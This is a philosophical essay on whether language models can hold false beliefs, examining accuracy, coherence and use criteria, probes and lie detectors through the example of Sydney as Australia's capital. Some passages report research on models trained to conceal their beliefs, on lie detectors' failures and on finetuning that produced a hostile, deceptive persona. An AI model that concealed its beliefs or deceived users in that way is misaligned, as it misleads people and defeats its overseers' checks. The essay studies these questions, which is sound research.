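Herrmann and Levinstein's list mainly lacks a way to rule out pretence. They acknowledge that "true at world w", where w is some possible world, would satisfy coherence as well as "true" does. The world of a story is one example. A model writing a novel in which Sydney is Australia's capital could represent that claim coherently and use it on every page. To find out that this isn't belief, researchers have to compare settings, as Van Leeuwen does, or instruct a model to pretend and see whether it passes the same tests.

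Van Leeuwen's list has no place for degrees of confidence, although a model that assigns 60 per cent probability to Canberra and 35 to Sydney has a kind of opinion. He also relies on perception, such as a visitor to Germany looking at the money in her hand. A model that receives only text can at best read a document, which may be wrong. If the model stops answering "Canberra" after reading the hotel brochure, it might be showing the vulnerability to evidence that marks a factual belief, or it might just accept whatever it reads.

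## Accuracy as a condition on the believer, not on each belief

Accuracy is the first of Herrmann and Levinstein's four criteria, and they apply it to a model's representation of truth as a whole. If every individual belief had to be accurate, nobody could hold a false one. A representation that marks 950 of 1,000 easy statements correctly meets the criterion, and "Sydney is the capital of Australia" may be one of the 50 it gets wrong.

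If the representation carries degrees of confidence, Herrmann and Levinstein would use a scoring rule that rewards honest forecasts. Under one such rule, the Brier score, giving probability x to a false claim incurs a penalty of x², so the penalty for Sydney is 0.81 at probability 0.9 but only 0.09 at 0.3. Confident errors count heavily against a representation, but it can still meet the accuracy condition despite a few of them if it is accurate elsewhere.

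They also don't require accuracy on every subject. An interpreter of an unknown language starts with whether it is raining, not with monetary policy. They require some accuracy because true beliefs are supposed to explain why models perform so well. If a model's truth markings were mostly wrong and it performed just as well, calling them beliefs would not help explain its performance.

### Charity in Davidson and Lewis

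The accuracy requirement is closely related to the principle of charity, the principle that an interpreter should treat a person's beliefs as mostly right. Davidson thought that we couldn't make sense of anyone's beliefs without assuming this. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* divides his principle into coherence, the consistency of a person's beliefs with each other, and correspondence, their agreement with the world. Accuracy is a version of correspondence.

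Someone who says that Sydney is Australia's capital is mistaken about Australia only if he is right about a good deal else, such as that Australia is a country and Sydney is a city in it. If he also denies those things, we should suspect that we have misunderstood his words. A model can likewise be wrong about Australia's capital if it gets the country's states and currency right, but not if its sentences about Australia are nearly random.

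Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, considers it crude simply to assign our own beliefs to Karl, the person being interpreted. His interpreter knows Karl's whole history of evidence and training, and makes allowances for it. She doesn't credit Karl with truths he has had no reason to believe, and she even ascribes to him "those errors which we think we would have made" on the same evidence. Lewis looks for one method of learning that would lead approximately from our evidence to our beliefs, and from Karl's evidence to Karl's. The fit is only approximate because training also affects how people learn, and Karl, for example, may never have learned to beware of hasty generalisation.

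### Accuracy or reasonableness

Lewis's advice seems well suited to language models, whose evidence is mostly text that developers have on file. Herrmann and Levinstein admit that reasonableness is philosophically the more appealing requirement, since whoever controls a model's training data and prompts could trick it into terrible beliefs, but they object to it on practical grounds. It is much easier to check whether a claim is true than whether it is the right conclusion to draw from most of the high-quality internet. They add that true beliefs lead to success, unlike merely reasonable ones.

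The two standards differ over misconceptions common in the training data. Schoolbooks and websites repeat that humans have five senses, although physiologists also count balance and the sense of where one's limbs are. A model that repeats this error can still meet the accuracy criterion by being right about most other things, but that gives us no reason to think it believes this falsehood. Under Lewis's principle we do have a reason, because most of us would have concluded the same from the same reading. Herrmann and Levinstein's complaint is fair here, though, because it is hard to say how strong the reason is. The training text also contains corrections, and someone has to decide how much a few careful ones should weigh against thousands of repetitions.

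Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Delusions of Large Language Models*, avoided the difficulty by controlling the evidence. They trained models on questions about fictional entities, which the models could not already know about, and mixed in wrong answers. Confident errors increased with the share of wrong answers, and increased faster when the wrong answers were concentrated than when they were scattered. A reader of the concentrated text would have had some reason to believe the repeated answer, so the models erred where Lewis's interpreter would expect them to.

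Some confident errors appeared even when the researchers had added no wrong answers. On average, each of these errors had 27 near neighbours in the training data, which were similar questions paired with the answer the model wrongly gave. Removing near neighbours and retraining cut confident errors from 0.7 to 0.1 per cent of all answers. This looks like hasty generalisation, which a careful human reader would probably have avoided. But people form many beliefs this way, so it would be odd to conclude that the model didn't believe its answer. Lewis's principle helps us predict errors, but a false belief can also be unreasonable.

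A model trained only on an encyclopaedia in which nearly every entry is wrong is a harder case for the accuracy criterion. Its representation of truth would fail any ordinary test set, so it has no beliefs by that criterion, but by Lewis's principle it has many false beliefs, which anyone brought up on the same encyclopaedia would share. Lewis seems to have the better answer. Herrmann and Levinstein require accuracy because true beliefs explain success, but this model succeeds at continuing the encyclopaedia because it represents falsehoods as true, such as that Sydney is the capital of Australia. They partly concede the point in a footnote, saying that reasonableness might be more useful for models trained on curated or synthetic data. The problem is milder when researchers implant one false claim in an ordinary model, because the model can stay accurate about nearly everything else.

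Herrmann and Levinstein say they begin with true beliefs for pragmatic reasons. They put off detecting systematically false beliefs until researchers can reliably find true ones. So the accuracy criterion helps to decide whether a model is the sort of thing that has beliefs, but not which of its falsehoods it believes.

### What an accurate probe may have found

A test set has to consist of sentences whose truth or falsity is settled and unambiguous, because someone must label each one. Among such sentences, truth coincides with many other properties, such as being widely believed, easy to verify online, or acceptable to say in public. A probe that detects "widely believed" will do about as well on the test as one that detects "true", and may do better if some labels are wrong. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, point out that a set of scientific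 facts used in earlier work includes the claim that humans have five senses.

The computer scientists Azaria and Mitchell had assembled that set of 6,084 statements on six subjects. They trained probes on five subjects and tested them on the sixth, so that a probe couldn't succeed by learning about cities or animals alone. Levinstein and Herrmann repeated the procedure on LLaMA 30B, a model from Meta, and then tested the probes on negated statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". About half of the negated statements were true, so guessing would score 50 per cent. The ranges below cover three layers of the model.

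| Subject | Original statements | Negated, no negations in training | Negated, some negations in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 81–83% | 37–41% | 53–60% |
| Companies | 72–77% | 43–56% | 57–63% |

The probes in the last column had an easier task because their training included the original versions of the test statements and negated statements about the other subject. They still did little better than chance.

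A probe that ignored the word "doesn't" would get about 18 per cent of the negated facts right, because it would be wrong wherever it had been right about the original sentence. The probes scored 37 to 41 per cent, which is between that and the 50 per cent expected by chance. They were probably responding in part to familiar content, such as the earth's orbit, whether the sentence affirmed or denied it.

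Researchers have since made progress on negation. *Truth is Universal* (2024) describes a classifier that separates simple true and false statements with 94 per cent accuracy. Other properties are harder to separate from truth. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues had three models play characters with false views, such as a conspiracy theorist, and tested eight existing probes on the 8,916 responses. Many of the probes failed to flag the characters' falsehoods. The failures were worst when true and false answers came under the same persona prompt, where a probe can't use the prompt as a clue.

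### The probe's mistake or the model's

Suppose a probe with a good record marks "Sydney is the capital of Australia" as true. The model may have the fact wrong, or the probe may be detecting something else, such as how often people write about Sydney.

Levinstein and Herrmann compare the probe to someone who forecasts share prices by reversing the advice of an uncle who is always wrong. The forecasts depend entirely on what the uncle says, but they aren't his opinions. We can tell his opinions from the shares he buys. Similarly, a probe's accurate readings may not be the model's opinions. Levinstein and Herrmann therefore adopt two further conditions from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding. The model must use the representation, and the representation must be capable of being wrong, or it could never be a false belief.

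To find out whether the probe or the model is mistaken, researchers could test the probe on popular errors that the model reliably corrects. For example, many people think that the Great Wall of China is visible from the moon. If the model denies this every time in a neutral condition but the probe marks it as true, the probe is probably tracking popularity. If the probe correctly marks a range of such errors as false and still marks the claim about Sydney as true, the mistake is more likely the model's. Researchers can then alter the activations that the probe reads and see whether the model's answers about the capital change. They should do this in the same kind of conversation as the original error, since the direction that separates true from false can shift as a conversation continues.

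Even with such checks, a probe's output is weak evidence on its own. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) tested lie detectors on 13 models trained to conceal their beliefs, after using the models' written reasoning and further tasks to verify that they held those beliefs. Detectors that used activations or output probabilities did much worse on these models than on models whose prompts induced them to lie. A detector that used the written reasoning still had a balanced accuracy of 0.82, partly because Cooney had selected beliefs that were visible in that reasoning. Cooney concludes that current lie detectors can't support confident claims about what models believe.

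### Error and ignorance

A model can also answer "Sydney" because it is guessing, and one answer won't distinguish a guess from a settled error. Suppose we ask two models for Australia's capital 20 times each, in a neutral condition. The first answers "Sydney" 18 times and "Canberra" twice. The second answers "Sydney" six times, "Melbourne" five, "Canberra" four, "Brisbane" three and "Perth" two. Sydney is the most common answer from both, but the second model's answers are much more spread out. Entropy, a standard measure of spread, is 0.47 bits for the first model and 2.23 for the second, which is close to the 2.32 bits expected if it picked among the five cities at random.

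However, a model that gives the same answer 18 times out of 20 may assign that answer a probability below 90 per cent. Researchers often sample at a temperature of 0.5, which makes likely answers more likely. When an answer is a single token, this setting squares each probability and rescales the results to add up to one. A model that assigns 75 per cent to Sydney and 25 per cent to Canberra will then answer "Sydney" 90 per cent of the time, or 18 times in 20.

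Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, propose measuring the strength of a belief directly from the model's probabilities. They would ask "Is it the case that Sydney is the capital of Australia?" and divide the probability of assent by the combined probability of assent and dissent:

credence = P(assent) / (P(assent) + P(dissent))

If the model gives 54 per cent to "yes" and its variants, 6 per cent to "no" and its variants, and the rest to evasions, its credence is 0.54 / 0.60, or 0.9. The formula leaves out evasions because a model may dodge a question for reasons unrelated to its belief. But this makes the formula a poor test for ignorance, because a model that gives 9 per cent to "yes", 1 per cent to "no" and 90 per cent to "I don't know" also gets a credence of 0.9.

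Perfectly consistent errors are common enough that researchers study them specifically. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) call a model's most probable answer a self-consistent error if it is wrong and 15 random samples all agree with it in meaning. (The error of the model that said "Sydney" 18 times in 20 would probably not count.) Across nine models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, inconsistent errors became much rarer as models grew, while self-consistent errors stayed about as frequent or increased slightly. The errors that larger models still make are therefore less likely to look like guesses.

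Detectors based on disagreement between samples were no better than chance at spotting self-consistent errors, and sometimes worse. This is almost true by definition, because these errors involve no disagreement. Probes trained and tested on the same question set did better. They ranked a wrong answer as more suspicious than a right one 75 to 86 per cent of the time for self-consistent errors, and 86 to 96 per cent of the time for inconsistent ones. The activations therefore contain some information that helps distinguish wrong answers from right ones, even when the answers never vary. That information could be a trace of the right answer, or it could only reflect how hard the question is.

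Tan and colleagues suggest that misconceptions in the training data may be one cause, but they didn't test this. One of their results counts against it as the main explanation. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same errors on only 9.6 per cent of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. Both models presumably read much of the same web text, so a popular misconception should have misled both. Llama is five times larger and may have learned more of the corrections, which could also explain some of the difference. Still, many of these errors are probably ones that Lewis's interpreter couldn't explain by pointing to the evidence.

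The number of errors that count as confident also depends on how confidence is measured. Xu and colleagues call an error a "delusion" if the model's confidence in it exceeds its average confidence in correct answers. For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on trivia questions, 21 per cent of errors qualified when they used the probability of the answer, and 78 per cent when they used the model's stated confidence. The psychiatric term is too strong under either measure, because above-average confidence doesn't amount to extraordinary conviction.

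A model may also make a confident error even though it has the right answer. Simhi and colleagues separated errors a model makes despite having the relevant knowledge from errors it makes without it. They tested this division by steering, which means altering a model's activations to push it towards factual answers. Steering should help only if the model has the correct answer. It reduced errors made despite knowledge by up to 22 per cent, and the others by less than 8. If steering turned "Sydney" into "Canberra", we could rule out plain ignorance, but we would still need to find out which of the two answers the model relies on in other tasks.

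### Whether predicting text can produce beliefs

Hofweber and colleagues also raise a doubt that measuring accuracy could not settle. They argue that truth is belief's standard of correctness, so a false belief is defective simply because it is false. Imagining has no such standard. If someone who isn't head chef at a French restaurant imagines that she is, nothing is wrong with her imagining, but if she believes it, her belief is defective, even if the extra confidence helps her in the kitchen.

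Pretraining sets a different standard, under which a model is supposed to match the way text continues and its internal states are judged by how well they help it do so. Hofweber and colleagues grant, for the sake of argument, that these states represent the world. But if a simple, false picture of the world predicted the text better than a true one, the false picture would be better by this standard. So a purely pretrained model that learned "Sydney" as Australia's capital, from text that mostly said "Sydney", would not be defective by its own standard. On their view, it would have no belief about the capital, true or false.

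Later training could change this. If human raters reward truthful answers, truth can become part of what the model's internal states are for. Hofweber and colleagues think that connecting a model to a camera, or pretraining it on text selected for being true, might have the same effect. Text that merely happens to be true would not be enough. Two models trained on the same true sentences could therefore have the same weights, so that no test of behaviour or activations could distinguish them. Strangely, only one of them might have beliefs, because only its developers had chosen the sentences for their truth.

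The argument may also rule out human beliefs. If a state can't be a belief when it serves some end other than truth, the same may apply to the states of our brains, which evolution shaped for reproduction. And if truth is still the standard for some human states because getting things right helps us reproduce, it could also be the standard for some states of a pretrained model, which predicts text partly by getting things right.

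Hofweber and colleagues have their own doubt about human feedback, because raters reward what they believe to be true. A rater who thinks that humans have five senses may mark down a model that lists more. If the standard were the rater's approval, a model's misconception that matched the rater's would meet it and would not be a defect. It seems more natural to say that developers want true answers and use raters as an imperfect way to get them. Schools similarly employ teachers who are sometimes wrong, and a pupil who learns a teacher's mistake still has a false belief.

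## Coherence of an error across wordings, tasks and conversations

A pupil who has learned from a teacher that Sydney is the capital of Australia will write "Sydney" in a quiz, repeat it in an essay and deny that the capital is Canberra, whereas someone who says "Sydney" by a slip of the tongue won't. Coherence, the second of Herrmann and Levinstein's criteria, requires the pupil's kind of consistency. They also want a model's marking of claims as true to be "rich", so a method that measures the model's attitude to "Paris is in France" and to "Proust was a French author" should still work when "and" joins the two sentences. They argue that without some of this coherence, we can't understand the model as viewing the world in roughly one way.

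### Four tests of "Sydney"

The simplest test is paraphrase. "Sydney is the capital of Australia" and "Australia's capital is Sydney" mean the same thing, so a model that believes one should affirm the other, including in French. Each wording needs a new conversation, because a model that can see its earlier answer may just repeat it. The wordings also need to be checked for equivalence. "Where does Australia's government sit?" differs from asking for the capital, since a government can sit elsewhere, as the Dutch one does in The Hague. Sydney is also a correct answer to "Which is Australia's largest capital?", because it is the capital of New South Wales.

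Logical consistency is the next test. For degrees of belief, its most basic rule is

P(p) + P(not p) = 1

The probabilities a model gives to a claim and its negation should add up to 1. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 when asked whether Sydney is the capital of Australia, and 0.4 when asked whether that claim is false. These add up to 1.3, which may be because the model is biased towards "yes". If the bias is the same for both questions, subtracting 0.15 from each answer corrects it, giving 0.75 and 0.25. A model with no opinion can pass this test by giving 0.5 each time. The test is harder to pass when the questions name rival cities, because Australia has only one capital, so the probabilities for Sydney, Canberra and Melbourne should add up to no more than 1. A model that gives 0.9 to Sydney and 0.8 to Canberra is probably agreeing with whichever city the question mentions.

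A third test is whether a model accepts what follows from other claims it accepts. Ward, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits*, gave models sets of three statements, such as "Birds have wings", "A blackbird is a bird" and "Blackbirds have wings". If a model accepted the first two, it scored a point for accepting the third and nothing for rejecting it. If it rejected either of the first two, the set didn't count. The most coherent model, Claude-instant-1.2, was also the most accurate, and model size made no clear difference overall. These models are now old. A model that said "yes" to everything would also get a perfect coherence score, so the score means little without the accuracy figure, which the paper also reports.

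In the Sydney example, the related claims might be that parliament sits in Sydney and that foreign ambassadors live there. Neither strictly follows from Sydney being the capital, as the Dutch case shows. It is therefore consistent for a model to place the capital in Sydney and parliament in Canberra, but if it took Sydney for the capital, we would expect its answers to treat Australia as an exception and sometimes mention this. If they never do, the error probably depends on the word "capital" and has little to do with what the model has learned about the country.

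The last test is for uniformity, Herrmann and Levinstein's requirement that one way of reading truth from a model's activations should work in every subject area. Before relying on a probe's result for Sydney, researchers could train the probe on arithmetic and botany and check that it correctly classifies statements about Australia's states and currency. Herrmann and Levinstein mention weak evidence against uniformity from Marks and Tegmark, who found that the truth direction for plain statements about cities differed from the one for negated statements. A model that tracked truth differently for different kinds of statements might still have beliefs in some sense, but it would have no single representation of them. A result of "true" for Sydney might then not mean the same as it does for the statement that seven is larger than two.

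### Coherence without belief

In 2022, Collin Burns and colleagues tried to find out what models believe by relying mainly on coherence. The idea is attractive because nobody has to label statements as true or false. For example, the number of stars in the Milky Way is either even or odd, so the probabilities of the two must add up to 1, although we don't know which is true. Burns and colleagues trained a probe to give each statement and its negation probabilities that added up to 1 without both being near one half. Herrmann and Levinstein tested the method in their earlier work and found it fragile, because rephrasing sentences with negations disrupted its readings.

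They blame the criterion, since many properties besides truth are coherent, such as the share of people who believe a claim. If 60 per cent of people think that Sydney is the capital and the other 40 per cent think it isn't, the two shares add up to 1. As long as each person is consistent, the shares obey all the rules of probability, so no test of probabilistic coherence could distinguish a probe that measures popularity from one that measures belief.

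A probe that tracks whether most people believe a claim, as a yes-or-no property, is slightly easier to detect. Suppose that Ann accepts two claims, Ben accepts only the first and Cara accepts only the second. Two of the three accept each claim, but only Ann accepts both. The majority therefore "believes" each claim but not their conjunction, so the probe would fail the test of richness. Such splits may be rare among the simple facts in a test set, though, so the failure could easily go unnoticed.

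An error that is only "true in this story" is harder to detect because a good story is consistent throughout, as in a novel where Sydney is the capital of Australia. Coherence is good at distinguishing a false belief from a slip or a guess, since neither should persist when the question is reworded. It doesn't distinguish a false belief from continuing a story, and it distinguishes one from going along with the user only if some of the tests take place where nobody has invited the error.

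### One degree of belief behind sixteen answers

Most tests of coherence compare two or three answers to closely related questions. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, instead tested whether a single number could account for a model's answers to 16 prompts about the same case. They used 500 cases in each of three areas. The cases concerned whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, whether a particular player in the hidden-role game Werewolf was a werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment produced the higher average result.

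Three of the prompts asked how likely the outcome was, as a number, as one of five ranges or on a scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely". The other 13 asked for a decision. One simply asked, for example, whether to screen the patient. The remaining 12 framed the decision in three ways, each at four levels of risk. At the 20 per cent level, the model had to

- screen if the probability of disease was at least 20 per cent,
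- accept or decline a bet that won four points if the patient had the disease and lost one point otherwise,
- or decide on screening when missing a sick patient cost four times as much as screening a healthy one.

These are the same decision for anyone who wants to maximise the expected result. A bet that wins r points or loses one is worth taking when the probability of winning exceeds 1/(r + 1).

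Smolin and Wilder's statistical model assumes that the language model has a degree of belief z, between 0 and 1, about each case, and that nothing else links its 16 answers. For the decisions, it has the form

logit Pr(a = 1 | z) = α + β·logit(z)

where a = 1 means taking the action and the logit of a probability is the logarithm of its odds. The researchers fit α and β separately for each prompt, and they require β to be positive, so that a stronger belief always makes the action more likely. The probability that the model states as a number varies around z, which fixes the scale.

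β measures how sharply the decision depends on the belief. Take the bet that wins two points, and suppose that α puts the tipping point in the right place, at one third. If β is 4, a model with z = 0.5 accepts the bet 94 per cent of the time, and with z = 0.2 only 6 per cent. If β is 0.5, the figures are 59 and 41 per cent, and the belief says little about what the model will do.

Smolin and Wilder fitted these numbers on some of the cases and tested them on new ones. They inferred z from the three likelihood answers and used it to predict the 13 decisions, then inferred z from the decisions and used it to predict the likelihood answers. They scored the predictions by concordance, the share of pairs of cases that a prediction puts in the right order. Chance is 0.5. The most capable of the nine models scored between 0.8 and 0.95, and z accounted for 60 to 90 per cent of the variance in their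 answers. Less capable models scored much lower. Their decisions still tended to follow z, but weakly and with a lot of noise.

One number was also enough. Giving the statistical model a second hidden number, or letting the curves bend freely, didn't noticeably improve its predictions. In a stricter test, Smolin and Wilder fitted one shared α and β on two of the areas and predicted decisions in the third. They did the same with the framings. The predictions stayed accurate for the best models but got much worse for weaker ones. For the best models, the same link between belief and decision held for kidneys and for werewolves, which is a behavioural counterpart of uniformity.

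Weaker models also responded to the framing, and often acted only at a higher probability when the prompt described the decision as a bet. Smolin and Wilder don't count this as proof that a model lacks beliefs. An agent that calls an event 60 per cent likely and then turns down a two-to-one bet on it may just dislike risk, and people do similar things. For the best models, the single question "How probable is it?" recovered over 90 per cent of the predictive power of all the other answers together, so researchers who can't run all 16 prompts could use that question alone.

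These results are good reason to describe capable models as having degrees of belief when predicting their decisions. Smolin and Wilder claim no more than this, and they acknowledge that a sceptic could accept every result and still deny that the models believe anything. The method doesn't require z to be accurate. A model that overestimated the risk of kidney disease in every elderly patient could still be fully coherent, so the method can in principle find false beliefs as well as true ones.

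These results are harder to extend to a question like the capital of Australia. All the questions concerned outcomes that the model could only estimate, so its degrees of belief could vary from case to case. For capital cities, a capable model's z would nearly always be close to 0 or 1, so there would be little variation to rank when measuring concordance. The prompts also never included a user's opinion, so a model could be coherent on all 16 and still defer to a user who suggested Sydney.

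### Which answers have to agree

Two people can disagree about Australia's capital without either being incoherent. Similarly, if a model answers "Canberra" to one user and "Sydney" to another, it contradicts itself only if both answers belong to the same believer. We therefore have to decide what holds the belief before we can apply the coherence criterion.

Chalmers argues that we don't talk to the trained model, for reasons set out in Beckmann and Butlin's *Where is the Mind?* (2026). The model is an abstract mathematical function, which need not be running anywhere. It doesn't change during a conversation, whereas a believer can learn. And it behaves so differently in different contexts that no coherent set of beliefs fits everything it does. He rejects the hardware too, because one conversation can pass through servers in New York, Texas and California, and each server handles many conversations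 at once. He settles on the "thread", a series of stretches of processing, each of which takes over the conversation from the one before.

Beckmann and Butlin also locate the mind in the conversation rather than the trained model, but they disagree with Chalmers about what happens when a product switches models halfway through. As a model reads and writes, it stores intermediate results that it uses in later steps, and these contain more information than the visible words. For example, when Claude had to rhyme with "grab it", a representation of "rabbit" was already active before it began the next line. A second model that took over at that point would receive the words without the plan, and might end the line differently. On Beckmann and Butlin's view, the conversation then has two minds in succession, while for Chalmers it is still one thread.

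The disagreement suggests a way to check whether the text of a conversation explains an error. If the conversation contains "Sydney" several times, we can give the transcript to another model known to name Australia's capital correctly. If the second model also continues with "Sydney", the text is probably enough to explain the error. If it answers "Canberra", something in the first model contributed to the error.

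A third possible bearer is a persona, by which Beckmann and Butlin mean a stable, recurring set of dispositions that reads as a character, such as the helpful assistant. Another such persona, an "evil" one, appeared when researchers finetuned GPT-4o on 6,000 pieces of insecure code. The model then gave hostile or deceptive answers to half of a set of unrelated questions, while versions trained on secure code gave none. In a small experiment, Beckmann and Butlin took a conversation in which Qwen 3 32B had come to call itself a "ghost in the machine" and altered only the stored traces of its persona, leaving the transcript unchanged. When they asked the altered model ten times who it was, it answered "language model" every time. The result is preliminary, but it suggests that a persona can shape a model's answers in ways that the text of the conversation alone doesn't determine.

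A persona might be a separate believer within each conversation, or one believer spread across all the conversations in which it appears. On the second view, if two users give the same persona credible but conflicting reports of a recent event, a single believer oddly holds both p and not p. Beckmann and Butlin reply that this is no stranger than a person believing different things at different times, since in both cases the beliefs differ because the experiences do. But a person's later belief replaces the earlier one, whereas the persona's two beliefs are active at once and nothing ever brings them together. For recent news, then, it seems better to attribute beliefs to the persona within each conversation.

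Attributing a false belief to a persona makes more sense when the error comes and goes with the character. If a model insists that Canberra is a cover story only when it adopts a certain conspiratorial persona, it is natural to call the persona mistaken. The schoolboy who has never opened an atlas is too shallow a role to count as holding a false belief. The model's internal marking of claims as true or false can also shift with the persona, which makes it harder to identify the model's own opinion.

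### How much belongs to the conversation

Smolin and Wilder tried to measure how much beliefs differ between conversations with the same model. They asked Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 to reason in words about 30 cases in each area, five times per case, without settling on a number. After each piece of reasoning, they asked for a probability five times, which gave 750 answers per model and area. Typically, about half of the variation in answers about a case depended on which piece of reasoning preceded them.

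That share doesn't measure how large the differences were. If all the answers about a patient lay between 28 and 32 per cent, half of the variation would hardly matter. A follow-up experiment put all 16 prompts after each piece of reasoning. Answers that followed the same piece predicted each other better than they predicted answers that followed a different piece, sometimes by a wide margin, but predictions across pieces still had some success. Both the trained model and the conversation therefore seem to contribute to the belief. The trained model presumably contributes more for capital cities, which need no deliberation, but the experiments didn't test this.

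A long conversation can change a model's answers much further. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, define a belief shift as a change from the answer a model gives with an empty context to the answer it gives after text has built up. In some experiments, a model debated moral dilemmas and safety questions with another model, or the other model tried to persuade it over ten rounds. In others, a model read up to 80,000 words by a political author, or did its own research on the web, and then answered survey questions on topics such as gun control. The researchers also gave the models tasks in which each possible action implied a stance. The table shows how often two of the models changed position.

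| Activity | GPT-5, stated | GPT-5, actions | Claude 4 Sonnet, stated | Claude 4 Sonnet, actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 54.7% | 40.6% | 24.9% | 40.0% |
| Persuasion with facts | 72.7% | 43.3% | 27.2% | 37.8% |
| Reading | 13.5% | 10.1% | 18.4% | 17.8% |
| Web research | 1.7% | 9.9% | 10.6% | 14.9% |

Statements and actions often changed by different amounts. Under persuasion, GPT-5 changed its statements much more often than its actions, and Claude did the opposite. If a changed answer always expressed a changed belief, we would expect statements and actions to change together more closely. The smallest measured changes may mean very little, because a nearly undecided model will sometimes change its answer without any new text.

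To find out why positions shifted after reading, Geng and colleagues also blanked out the sentences most closely related to each survey question, up to 200 of them. When Grok 4 read conservative works, it changed position on 90 per cent of a small set of questions with the full text, and on 83 to 90 per cent with the relevant sentences missing. It therefore seems to have picked up the general outlook of what it was reading more than particular facts or arguments about gun control. That is closer to narrative continuation than to learning. The researchers acknowledge that their measure of relevance was crude, so some arguments may have survived the blanking.

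All of these questions were moral or political, and a model that changes its answer to a moral dilemma might not change its answer about Canberra. The researchers also measured the shifts immediately and didn't follow them over time. But the experiments didn't change the model's weights, so any change of belief was limited to a single conversation, and a new one with an empty context would start from the original answers.

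### An error confined to one conversation

Suppose that, after reading the hotel brochure, a model names Sydney as the capital for the rest of the conversation, however the question is worded, and places the embassies there. Researchers then ask the same questions in 200 fresh conversations without the brochure and get "Canberra" every time. The trained model doesn't believe that Sydney is the capital, because such a belief would show up under neutral conditions. The false belief might still be attributed to the conversation that included the brochure.

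Consistency within one conversation is weaker evidence of belief than consistency across separate ones, because each answer can repeat the one before. A model may also continue a pattern of false answers. When Ward and colleagues placed many untruthful answers before a question, GPT-4 became less truthful, although the other models they tested did not. Researchers can reduce the problem by copying the conversation just after the brochure and asking each question in a separate copy. No copy then contains the answers to the other questions, though all of them still contain the brochure.

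A conversation may also say something consistently without believing it. Otherwise, going along with a user for long enough would amount to believing her. The conversation may have accepted the brochure's claim only to plan a trip, like the builder who budgets with the highest prices. To find out, the user could ask for help marking a stranger's geography quiz, where neither the brochure nor her own opinion gives the model a reason to play along. If it marks "Canberra" wrong, we have a fair case for saying that this conversation has a false belief, but if it accepts that answer, it had only been working with "Sydney".

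The verdict therefore depends on the pattern of the error and on the bearer:

| Where "Sydney" appears | Trained model | Single conversation | Persona across conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| In nearly every neutral conversation | Possible misbelief | Shares the error until something corrects it | Possible misbelief of the default assistant |
| In one conversation, after the brochure | No misbelief | Possible misbelief | No misbelief |
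| Whenever one recurring character appears | No misbelief | Possible misbelief while the character lasts | Possible misbelief |

Readers who are told that a model "believes" Sydney to be the capital will usually expect the error to recur across conversations. If the evidence comes from a single conversation, whoever reports the belief should mention that, partly because the fix is different. Starting a new conversation removes an error confined to the old one, while an error that recurs across conversations requires retraining or a correction in every prompt. If a product carries notes from one conversation to the next, though, the notes might include the brochure's claim.

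### How much incoherence a belief can survive

No model or person will pass every test every time. Herrmann and Levinstein set no threshold for coherence, but human cases help show how much is enough.

A woman whose office moved from the third floor to the fifth last month might give visitors the right directions but still press the button for the third floor about once a week. She clearly believes her office is on the fifth. Her lapses are rare, they happen when she is distracted, and she corrects them without being told.

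A man who learned at school that Canberra is the capital is a less clear case. He answers correctly in quizzes, but he pictures every news story about parliament as happening in Sydney, and he once told his daughter that the prime minister works there. It seems wrong to say either that he believes Sydney is the capital or that he doesn't, and a dispositionalist would call him an in-between case.

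He differs from the woman more in the pattern of his failures than in their number. Models can differ in the same way. Suppose that three models each answer "Sydney" to 16 out of 20 neutral questions about Australia's capital. The first answers "Canberra" to the other four, which follow no pattern. It is like the woman in the lift, and its error is coherent enough to be a misbelief. The second answers "Canberra" whenever the question mentions parliament, so it is in between, like the man. The third answers "Canberra" only when the question allows "I don't know" as an answer. Permission to express doubt shouldn't supply the right answer, so that model probably had it available all along, and its "Sydney" was never settled.

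A cut-off such as 80 per cent would treat all three alike. It is better to ask whether the exceptions follow a cue, and whether that cue should matter to a model that believed the claim. Some cases will still be intermediate, such as a finetuned model that calculates with a false law of gravity but rejects the law when asked. Listing the tasks in which that model relies on the law would be more informative than deciding whether it believes the law.

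## Use of the error in reasoning and action

The model with the false law of gravity relies on a claim that it rejects when asked. Conversely, a model might answer "Sydney" when asked for Australia's capital, however the question is worded, yet send every visitor who wants to see parliament to Canberra. Its error would affect nothing except its answers to that question. Such effects matter for the last of Herrmann and Levinstein's criteria, use, which requires that a model tend to rely on the representation, in a role appropriate for belief, when it computes its output.

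A pattern that a probe reads can correlate with the output without meeting this requirement. A car's fuel gauge tracks how far the car can go, but moving the needle by hand doesn't change the distance.

### Moving the needle

To find out whether a model uses a pattern, researchers can change it. Herrmann and Levinstein describe an early experiment of this kind, which Marks and Tegmark carried out in 2023. It had four steps:

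1. Record the activations for many true and false statements, and look for a direction along which the two groups separate.
2. Ask the model whether a statement such as "Paris is in France" is true or false, and note the probabilities it gives to "True" and "False".
3. Ask again, but alter the activations during processing so that the supposed marking for truth becomes the marking for falsity.
4. Compare the two sets of probabilities.

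If changing the pattern lowers the probability of "True" from 95 to 20 per cent (invented figures), and causes similar drops across many statements, the pattern probably helps to produce the answers. An equally large change in a random direction should have much less effect. If it doesn't, the researchers may have just damaged the model.

Intervening on a false belief should improve the model's answers. If a model marks "Sydney is the capital of Australia" as true and uses that marking, pushing the marking towards false should stop the model from sending people to Sydney to see parliament. It needn't make the model say "Canberra", because ruling out Sydney doesn't identify the capital.

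Testing whether a model uses a representation is easier for grammar than for belief. If researchers change a model's representation of "People" from plural to singular, the next word should change from "are" to "is". What a model does with a belief also depends on its aims. Herrmann and Levinstein note that true beliefs would help a model that tries to deceive as well as one that tries to tell the truth. If an intervention made a deceptive model believe that Sydney is the capital of Australia, the model would name a different city when asked. If that city were Canberra, the answer would look like an improvement.

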